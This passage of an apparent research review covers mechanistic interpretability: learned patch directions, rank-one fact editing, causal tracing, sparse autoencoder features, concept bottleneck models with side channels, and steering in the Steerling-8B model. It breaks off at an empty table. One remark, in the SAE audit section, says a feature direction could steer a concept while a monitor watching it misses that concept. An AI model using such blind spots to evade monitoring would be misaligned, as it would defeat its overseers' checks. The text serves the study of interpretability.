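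Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues also object that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer and probably won't work for other facts. They are right that this experiment reveals little about how the model recalls facts in general, but the objection matters less for fact editing, where people also fit each edit to a single fact.

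Both sides accept that these patches work and that such directions are common in MLPs. They disagree about what a working patch is evidence for. It is good evidence that the direction can control the answer, but the claim that the model stores information about the names in that direction needs evidence from runs without the patch.

### Why training favours these directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a general reason why patching a learned direction can have more effect than patching the whole activation. If an activation is split into orthogonal directions, the effects of patching each one add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others opposes it.

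In their example, switching inputs changes the activation by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two numbers. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The first of these effects exceeds 1 only because the patch also changes the second number, which switching inputs does not change.

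DAS usually trains a patch to make the new answer as likely as possible, so it favours directions of this kind. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction in the last activation before the output shifted the model's verdict on movie reviews three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, which brought the two effects close together across fourteen models.

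Patching the whole activation is therefore an easy way to check a learned direction. By this standard, even the residual stream direction in GPT-2 somewhat exaggerates the effect, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation. But the check can miss a direction that works by the wrong path if its effect is the right size. In the toy network with three numbers, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

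### How often learned patches take a dormant path

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a real language model, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four of them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and switched on only when a patch pushed later layers into an unusual state. Disabling the pathways showed which patches had depended on them.

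When Liu and Chen trained DAS on a task with "he" or "she" as the answer, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of the successful patches. On subject–verb agreement, they did so in at most 7% of successful patches in GPT-2 small but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways in these tests drove neurons to unusual values. When every neuron had to stay within its normal range, DAS used the planted pathways much less, and the share of successful patches on the pronoun task was 6–25%.

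The planted pathways show what DAS does when an easy shortcut exists, but not how common such shortcuts are. To measure this, Liu and Chen limited each later MLP neuron in the unmodified models to its range in normal runs with the same answer. If the decision collapsed, the patch had relied on unusual activity. With the standard methods, including DAS, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on it. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most important directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement relied on unusual activity.

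The low figure is reassuring only about pathways that push neurons outside their normal range. On the planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of the wrong-path successes when neurons left that range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. Checking how natural the patched activation looks, one of the usual controls for hybrid states, is no substitute. On the pronoun task, two common measures of naturalness did worse than chance at identifying the wrong-path patches.

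Liu and Chen made the search safer by adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. This cut the planted pathways' share in GPT-2 from nearly 100% to under 5% on the pronoun task, with only slightly fewer successes. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes another safer method. It finds subspaces that share as little information with each other as possible and only then patches them, so it never optimises the patch's effect.

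### Rank-one edits of stored facts

Permanent changes to a model's weights raise the same problem. A well-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to replace a single fact. An MLP multiplies its neurons' activity h by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME records the activity k at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and finds an output u that makes the later layers answer "Rome". It then changes the matrix to

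W′ = W + abᵀ, with W′k = u

The layer's output for any activity h is now Wh + (b·h)a. The edit is called "rank-one" because it depends on h only through one number, b·h, and changes the output only along one direction, a. b·h should be large for the Eiffel Tower and small for most other subjects. ROME picks the pair a and b that produces the desired output while changing the layer's outputs on ordinary text the least.

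Patching along a direction v does almost the same thing, since it adds a multiple of Wv that depends on v·h. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every such patch between two prompts, there is a rank-one edit with the same effect at the patched token. Conversely, a slightly more general kind of patch closely reproduced ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL. When they removed the part of the patch direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the patches raised the new answer's probability by less than 0.1% of the possible increase.

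So a rank-one edit needs activity that identifies the subject and an output direction that later layers respond to, whether or not the fact is stored in that layer. The edit can still serve its purpose of changing the model, but its success is weak evidence about where the fact was stored.

### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

Developers of editing methods often use causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They add noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the original activations in one place and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. In one example, adding noise to "The Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, they infer that the fact is located there.

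In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact helps in choosing which layer to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly and used ROME to overwrite each one at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing located there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8%.

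A ceiling effect accounts for some of this. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries a fact but not where one can best override it.

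Studies from 2026 disagree about how far this result extends. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) accepts the result, citing follow-up work on more models, and uses gradients to choose layers instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing can also be inconsistent, placing the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt.

However, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers with larger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a modest benefit from editing traced layers in Gemma3. On one test of generalisation, these edits scored 75.0, compared with 70.9 for always editing the last three layers and 76.3 for choosing layers separately for each input. *Knowledge Editing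 for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a correlation between tracing and editing success of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Three methods of locating facts agreed closely in both models, so poor tracing is unlikely to explain the difference.

Some of the conflict may arise because the −0.13 comes from comparing many facts at one layer, while the 0.98 comes from comparing layers. Tracing could identify a range of layers that suits most facts without helping to decide where to edit a particular one. *Moir* (2026) uses tracing in the more defensible way, to choose one range of six layers for each model.

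### Correct features whose removal does nothing

In the opposite failure, the label is right but the edit has no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit by Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, measures this in a small artificial model with known features, which squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions and keeps 22. Bal trained two SAEs on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the closest SAE direction. A common rule counts a feature as found if the absolute cosine similarity is at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature on its own and removed the matching SAE feature.

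In the better SAE, all 22 features passed the 0.90 rule, but for two of them (9%) the removal did nothing because the SAE feature had never been active. In a deliberately poor SAE, 18 passed, and three of those (17%) had the same problem. The paper's abstract gives 77% for the poor SAE, but that figure comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of 22 matched pairs, only one of which had passed the 0.90 rule.

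The two failures in the better SAE were among its closest matches, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In each case, the model had placed two features at opposite ends of one axis, and the SAE had learned a single direction for both. Since an SAE feature can't have a negative strength, it was active for only one end of the axis. When the feature at the other end is present, whatever it adds to the activation must go into other SAE features or the error term. All three failures in the poor SAE had the same cause.

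Yet the same directions were excellent for steering. When Bal pushed the two features in the better SAE below zero, the intended output rose 310 and 203 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. Steering with these features would therefore give precise control over a concept that a monitor watching them would miss completely.

These rates come from a tiny model and a handful of cases. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, but only seven passed a much looser threshold of 0.5. One of the seven was never active when its concept was present, but seven cases are too few to estimate a rate.

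Even a correctly labelled feature may change more than its label describes. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested SAE features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features predicted only one of these four properties, but steering with the best feature for one property often changed others too.

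## Concept bottleneck models with a side channel

A concept bottleneck model is built around chosen concepts from the start, whereas researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a network that has already learned its task. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced this design in 2020. In a bird classifier, for example, one part of the model estimates from a photograph whether each concept on a fixed list, such as a red wing or a hooked beak, is present. A second part, the predictor, names the species from these estimates alone. The training data include labels for the concepts as well as for the species, so people know what each estimate should mean.

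If the model misses a hooked beak, a person can set that concept to its true value and run the predictor again. The correction's whole effect passes through the named concept if the predictor receives only concept estimates and each estimate carries information only about its own concept. Many models violate at least one of these conditions.

### Why designers add a side channel

Lists of concepts are rarely complete. A list without "scales", for example, makes it hard to recognise reptiles. Designers therefore often add a side channel, a set of extra numbers that the model computes from the input without any labels and passes to the predictor along with the concepts. (Many papers call these numbers the residual, and some call a model with both a hybrid model.)

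In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a side channel can recover. They used only 22 concepts for photographs of 200 bird species, and only nine for photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

| What the predictor receives | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on animals |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated concepts, rounded to yes or no | 47.9% | 68.2% |
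| Estimated concepts and a side channel | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| True concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| No concepts (an ordinary network) | 64.8% | 92.5% |

The animal list really is too short, since even the true concepts give only 76.2% with the simple linear predictor used here. The bird list is much better than the first row suggests. With the true concepts, the predictor does better than any of the models, so most of the loss at 47.9% comes from wrong estimates. On birds, the side channel therefore probably makes up for the model's mistakes about the listed concepts more than for missing concepts. (All photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so the true concepts can also describe parts of the bird that a photograph doesn't show.)

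### Correcting a concept while the side channel stays fixed

When a side channel compensates for wrong concept estimates, correcting an estimate can make the prediction worse. Suppose a model scores the severity of arthritis as 2c + z, where c is 1 if the model detects a bone spur and 0 otherwise, and z is the side channel. One X-ray shows a spur and should score 2. The model misses the spur, so c = 0, but after training z equals 2 on images like this one, and the score is still right. If a radiologist then corrects c to 1, the usual procedure leaves z unchanged, and the score rises to 4.

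The outside share of this intervention is zero because the concepts and the side channel together form a complete cut, and the side channel doesn't change. The concept's label also describes the edit correctly. But the radiologist can't tell from the concepts whether the correction will help, because that depends on z.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proposes to solve this in training by adding a loss term that measures the model's error when every concept has its true value. This discourages the predictor from relying on its own wrong estimates. In a test on the 22-concept bird task with a side channel of 500 numbers, corrections greatly improved the accuracy of the model trained with the extra term, but did not improve accuracy without it. Even before any correction, the model trained with the term was right 73.3% of the time, compared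 with 47.6% for a model without a side channel.

But people rarely correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average prediction loss, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before the first correction.

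Verghese and colleagues then added a second term, which penalises any single correction that increases the loss. The share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and accuracy before correction stayed at about 78%. Harmful stages remained common, but this share counts any increase in loss, and the increases were small. The largest increase during partial correction averaged 0.0054 with the first term alone and 0.0004 with both. By comparison, correcting everything in a model trained with neither term raised the loss by 0.0198.

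The same paper also proves that good internal representations don't guarantee safe corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed that a harmless side channel should contain all the information relevant to the answer that the concepts lack (sufficiency), and that the information about each concept should stay in that concept's own estimate (localisation). Verghese and colleagues construct cases that meet the second condition exactly and come as close as desired to meeting the first, but in which a correction increases the squared error by an arbitrarily large amount. Harm on that scale requires unbounded outputs, so the theorem is less relevant to a model that only picks a species. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the effect of a correction depends on the predictor as well as its inputs, and the theorem supports this.

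Verghese and colleagues suggest that a correction can create a combination of concepts and side-channel values that the predictor never saw in training. Mixed runs of a language model can produce similar hybrid states. In concept bottleneck models, they can arise even without a side channel, for example if someone corrects "black wings" but leaves a related concept such as "dark colour" at its old value.

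### Comparing answers with and without the side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe a general model that covers most designs of this kind. It has three parts, which compute the concepts c from the input x, the side channel z from x, and the answer y from c and z. The probability of an answer is

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(z|x) p(y|c,z)

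where the sum covers all possible values of c and z. This is the default mode. In bottleneck mode, a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input replaces p(z|x), so the answer can vary between inputs only because of the concepts. Debot and Marra obtain p(z) from the side channel's values over the training data, or train the model to find a suitable fixed value. When they use the average value, bottleneck mode is a mean ablation of the side channel.

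The Sidechannel Independence Score is the fraction of inputs on which the model gives the same answer with the side channel on and off. A score of 60% means that switching off the side channel changes the answer on 40% of inputs.

For a sample of n inputs, Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that the measured score is off by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

In their example, a measured score of 60% on 1,000 inputs has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. But setting the right-hand side of the bound to 0.05 gives ε ≈ 0.043, so the interval should be about 55.7% to 64.3%. Under the bound, a margin of two points requires about 4,600 inputs.

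The score counts only changes in the final answer, so it can be misleadingly high when one answer is very common. If a model outputs "no" on 95% of inputs in default mode and on all inputs in bottleneck mode, the score is 95%, even though the side channel may determine every "yes".

The score also covers only uncorrected runs. The two modes can agree on every ordinary input and still disagree after a correction, because the predictor then receives an unfamiliar combination of values. Researchers should calculate the score again on corrected runs to find out whether corrections depend on the side channel.

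### Complete concepts and a linear predictor

A model can depend on its side channel even if the concepts contain everything it needs. In an example from Debot and Marra, the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present, a rule known as XOR. The concepts determine the answer, but a linear predictor can't compute it from them. Such a predictor adds up weighted inputs and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold, so each concept alone would have to push the total over the threshold, while both together would have to leave it below.

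The side channel can solve this with one number for each way of getting a "yes".

| Concepts present | z₁ (first only) | z₂ (second only) | z₁ + z₂ | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The predictor can ignore the concepts and just add z₁ and z₂. If the four cases are equally common, bottleneck mode fixes each of them at its average of 1/4. Their sum is then 0.5 for every input, so the model always gives the same answer and the Sidechannel Independence Score is 50%.

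Another model could use the concepts more. Suppose its side channel is a single number z that equals 1 only when both concepts are present. The total c₁ + c₂ − 2z then also gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. With z fixed at 1/4, the totals are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If the threshold is 0.25, only the last answer changes, and the score is 75%. No perfectly accurate model with a linear predictor can score higher here, because in bottleneck mode it must get at least one of the four cases wrong.

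In both models, everything in the side channel can be worked out from the concepts, so a measure of how much new information it adds would show no problem. Someone reading the linear predictor's weights would still learn little about how the first model uses the two concepts. Debot and Marra make this objection to an earlier measure, the concept completeness score.

### Training a model to rely less on its side channel

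Debot and Marra also add the difference between the two modes to the training loss, with a weight the designer chooses. They tested this on CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs. The model predicted some attributes, such as whether the person was young, and used others, such as grey hair, as concepts.

Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores. Adding the extra loss term raised the scores substantially, often with little loss of accuracy. Among models with a linear predictor, the most accurate one trained without the term was right 84.94% of the time, compared with 84.75% for the most accurate one trained with it. Many of the largest weights for "young" had belonged to unlabelled side-channel numbers, but with the term added, the largest belonged to concepts. The models also responded more to corrections.

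On a second task, adding two handwritten digits, the concepts specify which digits are present and so are complete. Models with a flexible neural network as predictor could reach high accuracy without the side channel, but they still used it unless the loss term discouraged this. As in the XOR example, models with simpler predictors were either accurate but almost fully dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. The exception was a model that applies logical rules to the concepts, which failed at first but was almost perfect on both measures after Debot and Marra gave it rules from decision trees. A readable predictor therefore doesn't have to rely on a side channel if its rules can express the task.

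Side-channel dropout is a simpler method that sets the whole side channel to zero on randomly chosen training batches, so the predictor must learn to use the concepts alone. In Debot and Marra's comparison on CelebA, it raised the independence score less than their own loss term did, and only to the extent that this didn't reduce accuracy. This is expected, because dropout trains the model to predict accurately without the side channel but doesn't penalise it for predicting differently when the side channel is on.

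Concept Channel Importance compares the importance of the concepts with that of the side channel as a ratio, which can differ a lot from the independence score. Suppose a model adds a contribution of +3 or −3 from the concepts to a contribution of +2 or −2 from the side channel, and answers "yes" when the total is positive. The concepts have 60% of the importance, but the independence score is 100% because the side channel never changes the answer. If the side channel contributes +4 or −4 instead, the concepts' share falls only to 43%, but the side channel now decides every answer. The independence score is then 50% if the side channel disagrees with the concepts half the time.

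A ratio can reveal influence that doesn't yet change the answer but could if a later correction brings the total closer to zero. But the ratio depends on how importance is measured. Debot and Marra, for example, compare the total size of the weights on the two channels. Making the side-channel values ten times larger and their weights ten times smaller would change this ratio without changing any of the network's outputs.

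### Leakage through the labelled concepts

Closing the side channel doesn't guarantee that only the named concepts affect the answer. Most concept estimates are numbers such as 0.91 rather than yes or no. A model could encode the species in these numbers by using 0.91 for a hooked beak on one species and 0.93 on another, and both would count as correct. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and interpretability in concept-based models* defines separate scores for leaked information about the task and about other concepts.

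In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain that leakage is so common because training rewards each estimate for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. In one test on the MPI3D image dataset, models had to identify an object's shape from concepts that give little information about it. An ordinary concept bottleneck model, with no side channel, was right 99.9% of the time, while two types of model that reduce each estimate to yes or no before passing it to the predictor were right only 24.2% of the time.

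Most of the first model's accuracy therefore came from information that its concept labels don't describe. But since it has no side channel to switch off, its Sidechannel Independence Score would be 100%. Debot and Marra avoid this problem in their experiments by rounding the concepts.

Leakage can also make corrections unreliable. Setting an estimate to a standard value for "present" erases any other information the estimate carried. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary model's errors.

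The proposed penalty pulls each estimate towards a value that depends only on its concept. The table compares ordinary models with models trained under the strongest penalty. Leakage here means the share of uncertainty about other task-relevant properties that the estimates remove, beyond what the true concepts explain.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty |
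|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, the penalty removed all the measured leakage, along with most of the accuracy that had depended on it. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points but left almost all the leakage. So the method isn't yet a reliable way to prevent leakage on realistic images.

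Espinosa Zarlenga, who counts side channels as a form of leakage, argues that some leakage is necessary and needn't make a model less interpretable. The evidence comes from the bird model with 22 concepts and 500 side-channel numbers, whose concept estimates were about as accurate as those of the model without a side channel. For each species, the two models' linear predictors shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights, compared with 4.45 for two copies of the model without a side channel that started from different random values. Without the extra loss term, the side-channel model's overlap was only 2.01.

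This is good evidence that the two models use the concepts in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that the concepts explain the hybrid model's answers, because the comparison leaves out the smaller weights. Five hundred small contributions can add up to a large one, and the hybrid model's accuracy is about 26 points higher.

Espinosa Zarlenga also says that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But such a model computes its predictions from the concepts alone, so the concepts do explain them, even though they don't contain enough information to determine the right answer. People may still prefer the more accurate model with a partial explanation, as Espinosa Zarlenga does, but they give up having predictions that the concepts fully explain.

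### Letting a correction update the side channel

If corrections go wrong because the side channel stays fixed, the model could change it too. In the residual stochastic models of Marcou and colleagues, the concepts and the side channel follow a joint normal distribution, and the model estimates for each input how strongly they vary together. When a person corrects all the concepts, the expected side-channel values move from μᵣ to

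μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (c* − μ꜀)

where μ꜀ holds the model's original concept values, c* the corrected ones, Σ꜀꜀ the covariances among the concepts, and Σᵣ꜀ the covariances between the side channel and the concepts. (All the values are log-odds.)

Suppose a model has one concept and one side-channel variable, the concept's variance is 1, and their covariance is 0.6. If an intervention moves the concept from −1 to 2, the side-channel variable moves by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If that variable started at −0.8, it ends at 1.0, so the corresponding probability rises from 31% to 73%. The predictor therefore receives both the corrected concept and a side channel that has been updated to reflect the correction.

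On the bird task, correcting all 22 concepts raised the model's accuracy from 68.2% to more than 90%. A linear predictor given the true concepts reached 84.9%, so the side channel still helped after the corrections.

However, the update may account for little of the accuracy gained from corrections. Marcou and colleagues also trained their models with a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term. When they left that term out and gave the side channel 500 numbers, corrections hardly changed accuracy, even though the side channel still updated. Espinosa Zarlenga's model, whose 500 side-channel numbers stayed fixed, responded well to corrections once its training included the term. A direct test would correct the same trained model's concepts with and without the update.

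The same test would measure the outside share. Suppose a correction raises the score of the right species by 4 when the side channel stays fixed and by 10 when it updates. At least 4 of the 10 then come from the concept the person named, while the other 6 depend on changes in numbers that nobody has named. Letting the side channel update makes the correction more effective but raises the correction's outside share from 0% to 60%.

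When a correction gives the model new information about the input, the update arguably makes the correction easier to understand, because it makes the model's internal state consistent with the correction. Someone who learns that a bird has a red wing should also revise their beliefs about whatever usually goes with red wings. But people also change concepts to find out what the model would predict if only the wing were different, and they can't learn that from an update that changes other things too.

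The update can also be wrong because it relies on statistical associations. On the animal tasks, correcting the first few concepts slightly reduced the overall accuracy of the concept estimates, before further corrections improved it again.

Users can see how far each side-channel number moved, which most hybrid models don't show, but they can't yet tell what the movement means. Marcou and colleagues show that the covariances differ between side-channel numbers and between two photographs, so a user can't learn one fixed rule for what a correction will change. They suggest these patterns might help identify what each number represents, but leave that to future work. Until someone identifies what the numbers represent, the update makes corrections more consistent and perhaps more effective, but not more interpretable.

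## Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in concept layer

The image classifiers in the previous section chose among at most 200 answers, so a short list of concepts could cover much of what they needed. A language model needs a much longer list because it can write about almost anything. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretability into models during training, has released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with a built-in concept layer. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

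*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Steerling-8B's developers labelled its training text with concepts. A language model tagged the passages of 6.6 million documents, and the developers merged the tags into a library of 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then used this library to label all the training text. Each label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a short passage, but doesn't identify the words that express it.

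### How the concept layer works

The concept layer comes after the last transformer layer, just before the model scores the possible tokens. It splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The labelled part k̂ is a sum of terms kᵢKᵢ, where Kᵢ is a learned direction for concept i and kᵢ is its activation, a number between 0 and 1. The unlabelled part û is a similar sum over 101,196 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The error term ε is whatever remains. In the later stages of training, the team limited the layer to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts per token.

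The model gives each possible token y a logit by multiplying h by a fixed list of weights W_y. This step is linear, so the logit is also an exact sum of three terms:

logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

As with a sparse autoencoder, the sum is exact only because ε is defined as the remainder. Replacing the concept activations with random numbers and recalculating ε would leave the sum, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. An edit to a concept activation can therefore affect the output only if ε is kept at its old value.

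Training makes the split meaningful. One loss term rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts. Another trains the unlabelled part to match what remains of h after subtracting the correct labelled concepts, and a third penalises correlation between the two parts. The team also applies dropout to ε.

### What the Concept Contribution score counts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts with a score called Concept Contribution:

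(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

They average it over predictions on text held out of training. The average was 0.851 after pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens and 0.876 after mid-training, a stage of 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. Instruction tuning raised it to 0.893.

Three invented predictions show what the score can hide.

| Prediction | Labelled term | Unlabelled term | Error term | Logit | Score |
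|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.80 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 0.80 |
| C | 5 | −4 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 |

Predictions A and B have the same score, although labelled concepts supply 70% of the logit in A and only 10% in B. Prediction C has the best score, but its two concept terms mostly cancel, and the error term supplies half of the logit.

The score also covers one token at a time, but the model's choice depends on differences between logits. Suppose the concepts contribute 9 to both "Rome" and "Paris", while the error term contributes 1 to "Rome" and nothing to "Paris". The score for "Rome" is 0.90, even though its lead over "Paris" comes entirely from the error term.

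The paper's results don't include a separate score for the labelled concepts. This score would be easy to calculate, because the released code, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, includes a notebook that splits each token's logit into the three terms.

One of the team's experiments shows how much the unlabelled concepts can affect the score. In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the score was about 0.90 when the unlabelled concepts had a full matrix of directions and about 0.80 when they had a compressed one. The labelled concepts' directions matched their names equally well in both versions, so the score changed without any sign of a change in how well people could understand the labelled part.

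Steerling-8B uses the compressed version, which takes about one-fifteenth of the space. The compression confines û to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions of h, even though û can include over 100,000 concepts. In the other dimensions, anything the labelled concepts miss has to go into ε.

Whether the unlabelled concepts count as explained depends on how well people can name them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the company names them from the tokens that each concept makes most likely. Some concepts have an obvious theme, such as British spelling or words for "you" in six languages. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model itself, most unlabelled concepts scored about 0.20–0.30, compared with 0.35–0.45 for labelled ones. A language model rated the two groups as about equally clear and useful, but it saw only their top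 tokens and names, so its ratings can't show whether a concept is active on the right texts.

### Why the model keeps its error term

Removing ε would automatically raise the Concept Contribution to 1.0. In an early description of the design, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) left out ε and passed only k̂ + û to the output, which cut the direct path from the final activation to the logits. They reported only small losses in accuracy compared with ordinary models.

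Madsen and colleagues later compared versions with and without ε at the 1.5-billion-parameter scale, and this time the difference was large. The version without ε predicted text much worse from the start of training and never caught up. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with ε. Guessing gives 25%, so removing ε eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. The team kept ε because they didn't know how this gap would grow in a larger model.

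The compressed matrix may explain part of the loss. Without ε, the model had to express everything through the labelled concepts and a 256-dimensional unlabelled part. A full matrix might have made ε less necessary, but the team didn't test that combination.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing ε from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the ablation, because the finished model had learned with ε available and dropout had prepared it to work without it. The result is also better evidence than the Concept Contribution that the concepts carry most of what the model needs for the benchmarks. But accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. The test also removes only ε, so it doesn't separate the effects of labelled concepts from those of unlabelled ones.

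Madsen and colleagues call ε "an uninterpreted channel", but Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a summary of the same research, lists ε as one of "three interpretable components". Madsen and colleagues' description is right, because knowing the size of a contribution doesn't explain what it represents.

### Steering before the concept layer

The simplest way to steer this model would be to change a concept's activation kᵢ inside the concept layer. With û and ε fixed, raising kᵢ from 0.2 to 0.7 changes each logit by exactly 0.5 × Kᵢ·W_y. Ismail and colleagues describe steering this way, and Madsen and colleagues call it "a closed-form edit on that term".

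But the method that Madsen and colleagues test works differently. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in gradually, in any order. To steer towards a concept c, the team adds its direction to the activations at all the masked positions:

h ← h + γe_c

Here e_c is K_c scaled to length 1, and γ is the steering strength. They repeat this addition at every layer from a chosen layer onwards. γ varies by concept so that one addition has the same maximum direct effect on a logit for every concept.

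The edit therefore happens before the concept layer. Attention and MLPs in the remaining layers transform the change before the concept layer splits the result. Some of the change may appear as a higher activation of concept c, and some may appear in other labelled concepts, in û or in ε. The exact sum at the end can show how the change was divided among these terms, but it doesn't ensure that the change goes to concept c.

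The chosen concept can contribute only a limited amount to the effect. An activation can't exceed 1, so if K_c·W_y is 2, concept c can add at most 2 to token y's logit. If the concept's activation rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the logit rises by 5, the concept accounts for 1.6 of that increase, and the other 3.4 must have come from elsewhere.

In the pretrained model, about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active in the concept layer, whatever the steering strength. The added direction could still affect the text, because the concept layer passes on all of h. A user watching such a concept's activation would see almost no change, even if the steering worked. Madsen and colleagues attribute the concepts' failure to activate to pretraining, which included no steering, so the model had never learned to respond to an added direction.

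To suppress a concept, the team subtracts its direction in the same layers and also lowers the logits directly. For each token v with a positive e_c·W_v, they subtract a multiple of that value from the token's logit. They leave the other tokens alone because subtracting a negative value would make them more likely. For a concept about publishing, this would have promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints". The change to the logits is easy to inspect because it amounts to a fixed penalty on a list of words. But it comes after the concept layer and works the same way whether or not the concept was active.

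### Training the model to respond

During mid-training, the team added four short phases of steering practice. They used text with labels for individual tokens, injected a concept's direction where the text expressed that concept, and added two losses to the usual prediction loss:

respond loss = −average of log k_c

express loss = −average of log p(T_c)

The respond loss falls as the concept layer activates the injected concept more strongly, from 2.3 at an activation of 0.1 to about 0.1 at an activation of 0.9. In the express loss, p(T_c) is the total probability of T_c, a set of tokens that are unusually common in passages with the concept. The express loss is necessary because a concept can be highly active without making those tokens more likely.

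To test steering, the team had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens for each of 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either average is low. In the prompting baseline, the team put the concept's name and description before the prompt.

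| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
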